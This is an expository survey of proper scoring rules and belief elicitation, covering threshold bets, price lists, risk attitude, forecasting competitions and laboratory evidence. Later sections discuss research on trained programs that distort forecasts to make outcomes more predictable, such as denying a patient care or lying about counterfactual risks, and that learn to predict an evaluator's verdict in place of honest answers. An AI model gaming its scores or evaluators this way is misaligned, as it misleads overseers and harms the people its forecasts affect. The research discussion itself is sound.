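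The theorem requires each reward to be left-continuous in the report, because its formulas treat the agent as taking the lottery when the threshold exactly equals the report. The zero-one score puts all its weight on λ = 0.5 but gives a reward of 0.5 for a report of exactly one half, which violates this condition. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the rigorous Savage representation is more general because it covers such cases. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives an integral formula that requires neither derivatives nor continuity.

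That paper also proves that the observer can choose any rewards for the case where the event happens, as long as they never fall as the report rises, and there will always be rewards for the other case that make the score proper. We can find them with threshold bets. For example, the improper linear score pays r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. Suppose we keep only the first reward. It rises at a rate of 1, so the weight at λ must be 1/(1 − λ), and the agent must lose λ/(1 − λ) at each threshold below r if the event does not happen. Adding up these losses gives a reward of r + ln(1 − r). The expected score is now r + (1 − b)·ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = b. The linear score is improper because 1 − r penalizes misplaced confidence too little.

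### The quadratic score as one random bet

The agent does not have to make all these bets. The observer can ask for a report r, draw one threshold λ at random, and carry out only the bet at that threshold. Suppose every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and winning is worth 1. If r is at least λ, the agent gets the ticket, which it expects to win with probability b. Otherwise it gets the lottery, which wins with probability λ. The expected payoff is

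∫₀ʳ b dλ + ∫ᵣ¹ λ dλ = rb + (1 − r²)/2.

The derivative with respect to r is b − r, which is positive below b and negative above it, so the payoff is greatest at r = b, where it equals (1 + b²)/2. Subtracting the payoff from a report of r gives the cost of misreporting:

(1 + b²)/2 − rb − (1 − r²)/2 = (b − r)²/2.

With b = 0.7, an honest report earns 0.745 on average. Reporting 1 means always getting the ticket, which earns 0.70, and reporting 0 means always getting the lottery, which earns 0.50. Reporting 0.9 does worse than an honest report only when λ falls between 0.7 and 0.9, which happens one time in five. In those cases the agent gets a ticket that it thinks wins 70% of the time instead of a lottery that wins 80% of the time on average. It therefore loses an average of 0.1 in a fifth of cases, or 0.02 overall, which matches the formula.

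The chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)²/2 if the event happens and (1 − r²)/2 if it does not. Both equal half the quadratic score plus x/2, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The report does not affect x, so the incentives are the same as under half the quadratic score.

### How much each threshold counts

If the observer draws some thresholds more often than others, the same procedure implements a different proper score, whose weight at each threshold is the probability of drawing it. Papers define these weights with different signs and scales. Here, scores are rewards, G is convex, and the weight at λ is G″(λ).

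| Score | Weight at λ | Total from 0.4 to 0.6 | Total below 0.1 and above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Spherical | 1/(λ² + (1 − λ)²)^(3/2) | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(λ(1 − λ)) | 0.81 | Infinite |
| Zero-one | All at λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |

Gneiting and Raftery's technical report gives the weight as −G″. This works for its quadratic score curve, 2b(1 − b), which bends downwards, but it would make every weight negative for its logarithmic score curve, b·ln b + (1 − b)·ln(1 − b), which bends upwards. Putting a minus sign in front of the quadratic curve and using G″ for both fixes this. The quadratic weight is then 4, twice the figure in the table, because Brier's original score counts the error twice.

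In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues count the error once and get a weight of 2. Flores and colleagues say the Brier score equals the average loss over evenly distributed thresholds, but with the costs they define, the score is twice that average.

The logarithmic weights add up to infinity, so they cannot be scaled into a probability distribution, and the observer cannot reproduce the full logarithmic score by drawing one threshold. If λ is restricted to values between 0.01 and 0.99, the observer can draw a threshold, and more than half of the draws are below 0.1 or above 0.9. The restricted score is no longer strictly proper, because no threshold separates a report of 0.001 from one of 0.005. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, gives the same warning about truncating the logarithmic score in experiments (Schlag, Tremewan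 and van der Weele, 2014).

The limit on total weight gives an argument for the quadratic score. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the slope of G, which is the difference between the two rewards, can only rise from −1 to 1, so the total weight is at most 2. The quadratic score spreads this total evenly, with weight 2 at every probability. Any other score within the same limits must have a weight below 2 somewhere, and Healy concludes that the quadratic score maximizes the weakest incentive. Schlag and colleagues prove a similar result. This is a good reason to choose the quadratic score if the observer has no idea where the belief will fall, but someone who expects probabilities near zero may prefer to put more of the weight there.

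The thresholds can also represent real decisions. Suppose a farmer can spend $100 to protect a crop from a frost that would cause $1,000 of damage. If protection prevents the whole loss, it is worth buying when the probability of frost is above 0.1, so the farmer faces a threshold bet at λ = 0.1. Other users of the same forecast face other thresholds, and the weights represent how much each kind of user matters.

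Flores and colleagues used this idea to criticise how machine-learning researchers evaluate classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. They had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers reported accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Using accuracy with the usual cut-off of one half gives all the weight to λ = 0.5, as if wrongly treating a healthy patient and missing a sick one were equally bad.

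Critics also object to averaging over every threshold, because doctors would never consider some of them. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range, for example 0.05 to 0.20 for a decision about a biopsy. The resulting score is proper but is the same for reports of 0.3 and 0.9, which is acceptable if both lead to the same treatment.

Two proper scores can disagree about which forecaster is better because they weight thresholds differently. Suppose the true probability of red is 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.58 while another says 0.81. The expected quadratic loss is 0.0144 for the lower forecast and 0.0121 for the higher one, so the higher forecast is better by that score. The expected logarithmic losses are 0.0307 and 0.0349, so the lower forecast is better by the logarithmic score. The lower forecast leads to wrong choices at thresholds between 0.58 and 0.70,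 and the higher one at thresholds between 0.70 and 0.81. The second range is shorter, but the logarithmic score gives it more weight per unit of length.

Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold before choosing any weights. A forecaster whose loss is lower at every threshold does better under every proper score. If the curves cross, as they do in this example, the ranking depends on which decisions the observer cares about.

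The correspondence between scores and thresholds is exact, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine several probabilities into one, checked it numerically. In one test setting, forecasts made by simple averaging scored 0.0891 bits per round worse than an ideal forecaster's on the logarithmic score. Adding up the losses at all thresholds with the logarithmic weights gave the same figure.

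### From an event to a quantity

An observer who wants a forecast of tomorrow's temperature can turn it into a collection of events: the temperature is at most 15 degrees, at most 16 degrees, and so on. A forecaster's full probability distribution assigns a probability F(y) to the event that the temperature is at most y. The *continuous ranked probability score*, which Gneiting and Raftery found less sensitive to extreme cases in their weather study, applies the quadratic penalty to each of these probabilities and adds up the results:

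CRPS(F, x) = −∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where x is the temperature that occurs and 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Each quadratic penalty is a bundle of threshold bets, so the whole score is a double bundle with one bet for every combination of a temperature y and a chance λ. An honest forecaster is on the preferred side of all of them. Gneiting and Raftery show that the score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

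If the temperature is 20 degrees, a forecaster who was certain of 21 was wrong only about the events with y between 20 and 21, and scores −1. One who was certain of 35 scores −15. When a forecast expresses no uncertainty, the penalty is the size of the error in degrees, so this score gives credit for near misses, unlike a local score. It also rewards justified doubt. A forecaster who considered all temperatures between 19 and 23 equally likely scores −0.58, which is better than the −1 for being certain of 21, the middle of that range.

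An observer who needs only one summary of the distribution, such as the median, can use fewer bets. Healy describes a list that keeps the lottery fixed at 50% and varies the event. The agent chooses between winning if the temperature is at least 15 and winning on a coin toss, then makes the same choice with 16 in place of 15, and so on. The temperature at which the agent starts to prefer the coin is its median, meaning that it thinks the actual temperature is equally likely to be higher or lower.

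### State a cut-off or fill in a list

The procedure of asking for a report and then drawing a random threshold comes from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964). *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* used it to measure how much people valued gambles. In procedures of this kind, a person states a price, a random draw sets the actual price, and the stated price decides only whether the trade goes ahead. The *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure* for beliefs replaces prices with chances. The agent states a cut-off r, the observer draws λ, and the agent gets the event ticket if λ is at most r and the lottery if λ is higher.

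The cut-off decides which prize the agent gets, but it cannot change the chance of winning either one. If it could, the agent would have a reason to overstate or understate the cut-off, as a seller does with a price when haggling. Schlag and colleagues attribute the version for probabilities to a 1973 paper by Ducharme and Donnell. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, names a 1981 paper by David Grether as the earliest known use but thinks the idea comes directly from Savage's 1954 book.

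This procedure still requires the agent to state a number, while a *price list* requires only choices. Each row of the list is one of the threshold bets, a choice between the same event ticket and a lottery that improves from row to row. The agent picks one option in every row, and the observer then draws a row at random and pays according to the agent's choice in that row. Healy's example for a belief has 100 rows, with the chance of winning $20 in the lottery rising from 1% to 100%.

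A false answer in one row matters only if the observer draws that row, and then the agent gets the option it likes less. Answering honestly is therefore at least as good whichever row is drawn, and sometimes better.

To save time, Healy suggests asking people for the row where they would switch columns and filling in the other answers. This turns the list back into a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure with a stated cut-off. The payments are the same either way, but the row-by-row version can be given to an agent that cannot express a probability, or that would attach some importance to stating one. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) describes a version with a clock, in which the agent bids against a robot in a rising auction and stops when the chance on the clock reaches its belief. The agent does not have to state a number, but if the robot drops out first, the observer learns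 only that the agent's belief is at least the chance the clock had reached.

A practical list has a limited number of rows, so the row where the agent switches gives a range for its belief rather than an exact value. Suppose the rows are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent believes red has probability 0.7. It takes the ticket in the rows from 0.1 to 0.6 and the lottery in the rows from 0.8 to 1. At 0.7 the two options are equally good, and the agent may take either. If it takes the ticket, the observer can conclude that b is between 0.7 and 0.8; if it takes the lottery, that b is between 0.6 and 0.7. An agent with a belief of 0.74 would also take the ticket at 0.7 and the lottery at 0.8, so the observer cannot distinguish it from an agent with a belief of 0.7 that takes the ticket at 0.7. Bruner (2008) makes the same point about lists that measure attitudes to risk.

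Moving the rows to 0.05, 0.15 and so on would put 0.7 in the middle of a range, but the range would be just as wide. Narrowing it requires more rows. Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, keep the work manageable by having people complete a coarse list first and then a finer list covering the range where they switched.

Adding rows weakens the incentive in each. With ten equally likely rows, an agent with b = 0.7 that wrongly takes the lottery at 0.6 lowers its chance of winning by 0.1 if that row is drawn, but by only 0.01 overall. Healy mentions drawing rows near the expected switch point more often, which is a way of choosing the weights, but considers equal chances simpler to explain.

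An evaluator measuring average performance over many events can ask a single question about each. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), the evaluator draws a threshold λ and learns only whether a program's probability is below it. If the event happens and the probability was below λ, the penalty is 2(1 − λ). If the event does not happen and the probability was above λ, the penalty is 2λ. Otherwise it is zero. The average penalty equals the average quadratic penalty, even though the evaluator never sees a probability.

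A single answer gives a very noisy estimate of the penalty. For a probability of 0.7 and an event that happens, the quadratic penalty is 0.09, but the estimate from one question has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Averaging over 1,000 independent events reduces the standard deviation to at most about 0.018. For the logarithmic score, the standard deviation for a single event has no upper limit.

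People who answer a list row by row sometimes switch more than once. Suppose an agent takes the ticket up to 0.5, the lottery at 0.6, the ticket again at 0.7 and the lottery from 0.8. Taking the lottery at 0.6 implies a belief of at most 0.6, and taking the ticket at 0.7 implies a belief of at least 0.7, so no single belief explains both. We can't tell from the list which answer was a slip. If it was the one at 0.7, b is between 0.5 and 0.6, and if it was the one at 0.6, b is between 0.7 and 0.8.

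Most of the research on repeated switching uses lists that measure attitudes to risk. Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021), in *Multiple Switching and Data Quality in the Multiple Price List*, found evidence that people who switch repeatedly have misunderstood the task. Bruner (2011) read out a script stressing that a single decision would determine what each person earned. In one format, the rate of repeated switching was 13.3% without the script and 2.3% with it. In a second format, the script cut the rate from 25.8% to 6.7%.

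Some experimenters exclude people who switch repeatedly, and asking for a single switching point keeps repeated switching out of the data. Neither method guarantees that the remaining answers are sound, because Yu and colleagues also found poor decisions among people who switched only once. An agent that understands the list can also switch repeatedly if it chooses at random when the ticket and the lottery are almost equally good.

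## Check whether the agent has reason to report honestly

A strictly proper score makes honesty optimal for an agent that wants to maximize its expected score and whose report affects nothing else it cares about. The observer must also learn the outcome to score the report, and the agent must understand how the report is scored, or at least trust the observer's assurance that honesty is optimal. Any of these conditions can fail, and the failures distort reports in different ways.

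| Condition | What happens if it fails | Effect on the report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent values the score linearly | A risk-averse agent evens out its rewards | Towards 0.5 | Correct for risk attitude, or pay in chances of a prize |
| The agent has no other stake | It insures itself or steers the observer | Depends on the stake | Remove the stake or ask someone else |
| Pay depends on the score, not on rank | The agent gambles on coming first | Usually towards 0 or 1 | Award the prize by a lottery based on scores |
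| The report does not change the event | The agent makes the event more predictable | Away from its own belief | Keep the forecast sealed, or make forecasters compete |
| The observer learns the outcome | The agent predicts the evaluator's verdict | Towards that verdict | Only partial remedies |
| The agent understands the payments | It misjudges which report is best | Towards 0.5 in some experiments | Simpler instructions or questions |

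### Risk attitude

Suppose the observer pays the quadratic score in dollars, and the agent's utility is the square root of the payment. A report of r earns r(2 − r) dollars if the ball is red, which is 1 − (1 − r)² multiplied out, and 1 − r² dollars if it is blue. With b = 0.7, the agent's expected utility is

0.7·√(r(2 − r)) + 0.3·√(1 − r²).

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

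r/(1 − r) = (0.7/0.3) · √((1 − r²)/(r(2 − r))).

The left-hand side is the odds the agent reports, and 0.7/0.3 is the odds it believes. The square root is of the ratio of the reward for blue to the reward for red. It is below 1 whenever r is above one half, so the agent understates its belief. The solution is r ≈ 0.653. Compared with an honest report, this raises the reward for blue from $0.51 to $0.57 and lowers the reward for red from $0.91 to $0.88. The agent gives up about a fifth of a cent on average to narrow the gap between the two rewards.

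The same agent reports 0.83 if its belief is 0.9, and reports honestly if its belief is 0.5. An agent that likes risk instead reports probabilities that are too extreme. Attitudes to risk also distort choices from menus of gambles. In Healy's three-item menu, a risk-neutral agent takes the sure $75 if its belief is between 0.25 and 0.75, while an agent with square-root utility takes it if its belief is between 0.13 and 0.87.

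Healy credits Savage with two remedies. The simpler one is to keep the payments small. If the agent thinks of the payment as an addition to $100 it already has, its best report in the example is 0.6996. But with small payments, the agent also loses little by being careless, and not everyone adds a laboratory payment to their savings before judging it.

The observer can also correct the reports instead of changing the payments. Offerman and colleagues suggested in 2009 asking people about events with known probabilities and using the answers to interpret their other reports. If someone says 0.65 for drawing a red ball from a bag that they know holds seven red balls in ten, the observer reads their 0.65 for an oil well as 0.7. This requires extra questions and assumes that the person distorts both reports in the same way. It also works badly for someone so cautious that they give nearly the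 same report for a wide range of beliefs, because small slips in the report then cause large errors in the corrected probability.

### Pay in chances of a prize

Savage's other remedy was to let the score determine the agent's chance of winning a prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned this into a procedure that many experimenters now use. The observer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent wins a fixed prize if its squared error is smaller than that number. Its chance of winning is therefore one minus its squared error. An agent that reports 0.7 wins with probability 0.91 if the ball is red (a squared error of 0.09) and 0.51 if it is blue (a squared error of 0.49).

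There are now only two outcomes for the agent to value. If u is its utility function, its expected utility is

u(nothing) + (chance of winning) · (u(prize) − u(nothing)).

As long as the agent prefers the prize to nothing, its expected utility is highest when its chance of winning is highest, whatever the shape of u. That chance is 0.79 − (r − 0.7)², which is largest at r = 0.7, so even the agent with square-root utility reports 0.7.

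A goal scored only as success or failure already has this feature, with success as the prize, but the protection holds for only one goal at a time. Suppose an agent makes two bets on the same draw from the bag and needs to win only one. It can bet once on red and once on blue, which guarantees a win whatever it believes. An observer who counted its choices would find q = 0.5.

The binarized rule also requires the agent to combine subjective and objective chances. To see that 0.7 is the best report, the agent must treat a 0.7 chance of a 91% lottery and a 0.3 chance of a 51% lottery as a single 79% chance. Healy describes the experimental evidence that people do this as "pretty negative", except in the case of scoring rules. A price list does not depend on this assumption, because the agent only has to choose the option it prefers in each row.

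Hossain and Okui had each participant use both the binarized rule and the ordinary quadratic score, and found that reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each participant only one rule and found the same advantage.

### A stake in the outcome

An agent may have a stake in the event apart from its score. If it maximises expected money and cannot influence the event, this stake doesn't change its incentive to report honestly. Suppose it gives red a probability of 0.7 and already owns a ticket that pays $1 on red. The ticket adds $0.70 to its expected payoff whatever it reports, so an honest report is still best.

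If the agent is risk-averse, the score becomes a form of insurance. With square-root utility, b = 0.7 and the quadratic score in dollars, owning the ticket lowers the best report from 0.65 to 0.58. The agent is already better off if the ball is red, so it uses the score to improve its position if the ball is blue. Paying in chances does not solve this. If the binarized rule offers a $1 prize, winning it adds 1 to the agent's utility when the ticket has lost but only √2 − 1, or 0.41, when the ticket has paid. The agent weights the two cases accordingly and reports

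(0.7 × 0.41)/(0.7 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

So the rule that removes the effect of risk attitude when there is no stake gives a worse answer here than the plain quadratic score. Experimenters usually look for such hedging between a belief question and another paid task. Healy's survey lists two studies that looked for it, and one found no hedging while the other found very little.

Stakes are more dangerous when the observer will act on the report. Suppose an oil company drills if its geologist reports a probability of at least 0.5, and pays her $10 times her quadratic score. If she believes 0.3, she loses only 10 × 0.2² = $0.40 on average by reporting 0.5, so lying is worthwhile if she privately gains more than 40 cents from drilling. To outweigh a gain of $100, the company would have to pay more than $2,500 for a perfect score. Even then, a geologist who believes 0.49 would lose only about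 25 cents on average by reporting 0.5. The company would do better to remove the private gain or ask a geologist who has none.

### A prize for the best forecaster only

Competitions often reward only the highest score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can give forecasters a strong reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has probability 0.9. If they all report 0.9, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. One who reports 0.95 instead has the best score whenever the event happens, and so wins with probability 0.9.

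The winner may also be a poor forecaster. If three people forecast the draw from the bag and report 0.7, 1 and 0, the one who reports the true probability, 0.7, cannot win, because the report of 1 scores best if the ball is red and the report of 0 scores best if it is blue. Scoring forecasters over many events reduces this problem, but they still have an incentive to exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for them to travel to a conference.

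Making each forecaster's chance of the prize proportional to their score does not restore honesty. With two forecasters who both believe 0.9, one who reports 0.8 raises their chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.509. The total by which the organiser divides depends on the outcome, which is also what makes skill scores improper. Witkowski and colleagues therefore adjust the chances by subtraction. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

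1/n + (1/n) · (own quadratic score − average quadratic score of the others).

These chances are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects only their own score, so honest reporting is strictly best. Risk attitude doesn't matter because there is a single prize.

Rewarding honest reports in this way leaves much to luck. If one forecaster reports the true probability of 0.7 and the other reports 0.9, the better one wins with probability only 0.52. For a longer competition, the organiser runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that the most accurate forecaster wins then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. The proof requires the events to be independent, and forecasters who think the events are linked may again have a reason to misreport.

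### When the forecast changes the event

So far, the agent could not affect whether the event happened. Now suppose a student about to take a test has a 0.6 chance of passing if they try. After the test, an experimenter will ask for the probability that they passed and pay them the quadratic score. A student who tries and reports honestly has an expected score of 0.76, but one who fails on purpose and reports 0 is certain to get 1.

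The random-threshold procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak gives the student no such reason to fail. Its expected payoff for an honest report is (1 + b²)/2, which is 0.68 for the student who tries and 0.50 for the one who fails on purpose. The procedure differs from half the quadratic score only by x/2, which matters only when the agent can influence x. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies which questions an experimenter can ask without changing how people behave in the original task. Asking how much someone expects to improve between two halves of a test could tempt them to do badly in the first half. The experimenter can still ask this if the payment for the belief is small enough compared with the payment for the test.

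In other cases the forecast itself changes the event. Suppose that publishing a forecast that a bank will fail frightens its depositors, so that a published report of r makes the probability of failure 0.3 + 0.5r. A report of 0.6 is *self-consistent*, because the bank then fails with probability 0.6. Substituting 0.3 + 0.5r for the belief in the expected quadratic score gives

0.7 + 0.1r.

The agent does best by reporting 1, which earns an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the self-consistent report. The bank then fails with probability 0.8, so the agent has made the failure more likely and still reports a probability it knows is wrong. The error is smaller when the report has less influence. If the probability of failure is 0.45 + 0.25r, the self-consistent report is again 0.6, but the agent reports 0.65 and the bank fails with probability of about 0.61.

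The cause is the convex curve G behind every proper score. An honest agent with belief b expects to score G(b), so an agent that can move the event's probability has a reason to push it towards a higher part of the curve. Near a self-consistent report, a small inaccuracy barely lowers the expected score, while the shift in probability raises it by more. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that the best predictions when the agent has such influence are typically not self-consistent. The incentive affects the agent's reports only if the agent takes its own influence into account. According to Hudson, a trained program might do so if it searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers select among programs by how well they have scored.

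Sometimes no self-consistent report exists. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any prediction up to 70% therefore makes the true risk 90%, and any higher prediction makes it 20%. Under the quadratic score, a prediction of 70% scores 0.87, while any higher prediction scores less than 0.59. The best-scoring prediction is therefore 70%, which denies the patient extra care.

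Keeping the forecast sealed until the outcome is known would remove its influence, but then the hospital could not use it. The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one for each treatment, and score only the one for the treatment it gives. But the agent could then gain by lying. A death rate of 90% is easier to predict than one of 20%, with expected scores of 0.91 and 0.84 for honest predictions. The agent can secure the higher score by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the extra care, so nobody tests the false claim. Other researchers had shown that an agent has no reason to do this if the hospital picks the treatment at random and gives each one some chance of being picked, but a hospital can hardly commit to that.

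Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each with the difference between its own score and the average of the others' scores. Making the outcome more predictable then raises all their scores equally, so nobody's reward increases. Suppose one forecaster claims that the risk with extra care is 95% and another honestly says 20%. The hospital goes by the more favourable prediction for each treatment, so it gives the extra care. The honest forecaster's expected score is 0.56 higher than the liar's, so its expected reward is 0.56 and the liar's is −0.56. Two forecasters who told the same lie would each get zero, and either could do better by telling the truth. The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and collusion would defeat the purpose.

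### When nobody observes the outcome

A scoring rule needs a known outcome, but an observer may never learn whether a suspect was guilty, or how a patient would have fared under the other treatment. Rules for such cases usually compare one person's answers with other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) draws on a sizeable literature about these rules.

One of these, the *Bayesian truth serum*, comes from a 2004 paper by Dražen Prelec. Each person answers a question and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% of people give an answer and the geometric average of the predictions for it was 25%, the bonus is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. People also lose points for inaccurate predictions. As Healy summarizes the theorem, honesty is an equilibrium in a large group, under an assumption about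 how people's opinions are related. This means each person does best to be honest if the others are, whereas with a proper score honesty is best whatever anyone else does.

The score can also depend on an evaluator's verdict instead of the outcome. Suppose a program believes that a piece of code contains a bug with probability 0.7. An engineer who checks the code finds half of all bugs and never reports one that is not there. If the engineer's verdict determines the score, the program's best report is 0.35, the probability that the engineer reports a bug. The score is still strictly proper, but it now elicits the program's belief about the engineer's verdict.

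In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove results about training a program in this position. They call a variable *latent* if the person asking about it cannot observe it directly. One theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a program could learn to predict, every program that does as well as possible in all circumstances gives the answers the evaluator would accept instead of its own best guesses. Another shows that if the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, an honest program and one that predicts the evaluator behave identically in training. A training method that goes only by performance is therefore not guaranteed to produce the honest one.

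The paper's appendix describes scoring rules as closely related to this problem but distinct from it. A scoring rule takes the agent's goals as given and makes honesty the agent's best strategy in a particular situation. Friedl and colleagues want training to shape the agent's goals so that it answers honestly even when nobody will reward or check the answer. They also want the agent to give a plain statement, such as "the sun is shining", whereas under a scoring rule it would give a probability for every kind of weather.

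Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most likely, and cite a 2014 proof that no scoring rule can elicit it. That seems too strong for their own setting, in which variables have separate, countable values. Healy points out that paying a prize for the right answer is enough to elicit the most likely value. The chance that a single answer is exactly right is usually negligible only when there are very many possible values, and then one can ask for an interval. Friedl and colleagues themselves argue that an agent rewarded for true answers will give its best guess. The difference about situations without rewards is more important, because a scoring rule gives the agent no incentive when answers aren't scored.

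### Do people respond to the incentives?

The binarized rule handles any attitude to risk, so experimenters had reason to expect honest reports from it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested it in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, using a setting where they knew the right answer. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance, for example two in ten, that the computer would select the red one. They used a slider to report the probability of red, so an honest participant only had to repeat the number on the screen. Each student did this in ten rounds, with a prize of $8 at stake, and in each round gave two more reports after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn.

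In every version of the experiment, Danz and colleagues told participants that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else participants learned about the payments. In the most transparent version, the screen showed the chance of winning under each colour for the report selected on the slider. Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false.

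| Information about payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the rule, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only the assurance that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

With exact information, 15% of participants repeated the stated chance every time, compared with 50% of those who had only the assurance. The false reports missed by an average of 17 percentage points, too much to be slips of the slider. When the stated chance was not 50%, 54% of the false reports lay between it and 50%, and 33% lay between it and the nearer end of the scale. This bias towards the centre did not appear when participants had only the assurance.

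The payments may explain why. A participant who knows that red has a chance of 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance falls by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%. Someone who compares the two numbers on the screen without weighting them by how likely each urn is will think the lower report is better. One participant said they stayed at 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the prize "regardless of which urn was selected".

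Danz and colleagues found no link between false reports and the participants' measured attitudes to risk. They also asked 162 people to choose among the lottery pairs without mentioning beliefs, and most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance, about half chose a pair closer to the centre. So the problem is not only in how the experimenters asked for a probability. Among participants who began with only the assurance but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

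Errors of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women, asking participants how likely they were to have come first in their group. When participants were not given details of the payments, men put this probability 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. The gap was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, among participants who were given the details. An economist who had only the second set of reports would have concluded that men and women did not differ in confidence.

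### Attempts to repeat the result

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Their reanalysis makes a mistake in the original analysis unlikely, but it cannot show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment planned for 140 people at a conference but ended up with eight participants.

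The strongest contrary evidence comes from Healy and Kagel, who put people in pairs, required each pair to agree on a report and read their chat messages. If participants were shading their reports to get better lotteries, some would presumably say so. Among the 122 people under the binarized rule, the messages of only two pairs showed them departing from what they believed. When people answered alone and the known chance was 60%, 97% gave the right number under the binarized rule, compared with 92% of those who had no details. When the chance was 50%, the binarized rule did worse, with 85% correct against 94%.

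Healy suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including that a slider encourages inexact answers, while Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. The slider cannot be the whole explanation, because the Pittsburgh participants who had only the assurance used it too and made half as many errors. The Pittsburgh screen also displayed the stated chance less prominently than the payments, which may matter more. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a bias toward central answers in reported beliefs even after ruling out faulty incentives and hedging, and suspect that people are drawn to the middle of a scale. That may add to the errors in Pittsburgh, but it does not explain why showing the payments made them worse.

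Online studies also give little support to complicated payments. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon compared a flat fee with the binarized rule and a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. For events with known probabilities, they found no difference in average accuracy. The flat fee took the least time, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure was the hardest to understand.

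A later comparison was less favourable to the incentives. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure also reduced accuracy, but by less. People with better numerical skills made fewer errors under that procedure, but not under the binarized rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper, adds that some participants who found the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure difficult put in more effort and became more accurate.

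### Whether to keep the incentives

The case against paying for accuracy is strongest for questions like those in these experiments, where the right answer was on the screen or easy to work out and nobody had a reason to hide it. Incentives could do little good there, while complicated payments could still confuse people. The case is weaker when an observer wants a geologist to spend a week studying a well, or asks people for beliefs they might find embarrassing. Even in the laboratory, Healy and Kagel found that people without details of the payments did worst on the harder questions. They suggest that the details may help people concentrate when the answer takes some thought.

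Earlier studies also favour incentives on the whole. Danz and colleagues cite experiments in which proper scores outperformed improper ones, and others in which paying for accuracy worked better than not paying. Healy's survey reports more mixed results. In one study, reports varied more without incentives, but in another the quadratic score did no better than a flat fee. In a third, proper and linear scores gave similar reports in the early rounds and different ones later, which suggests that people need time to learn how to exploit an improper score.

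Healy and Kagel saw little sign of that discovery. They also tried the linear score, under which anyone with a belief above one half should report 1. In preliminary results from more than 30 people, only one suggested doing this in the chat, and their partner dismissed the idea. If people hardly respond to a score that rewards lying, their honesty under a proper score probably owes little to the score. It would be risky to assume that the score has as little effect on a professional forecaster with years of practice, or on a program that a developer has optimised for it, because the linear score badly distorted the fitted weather forecasts.

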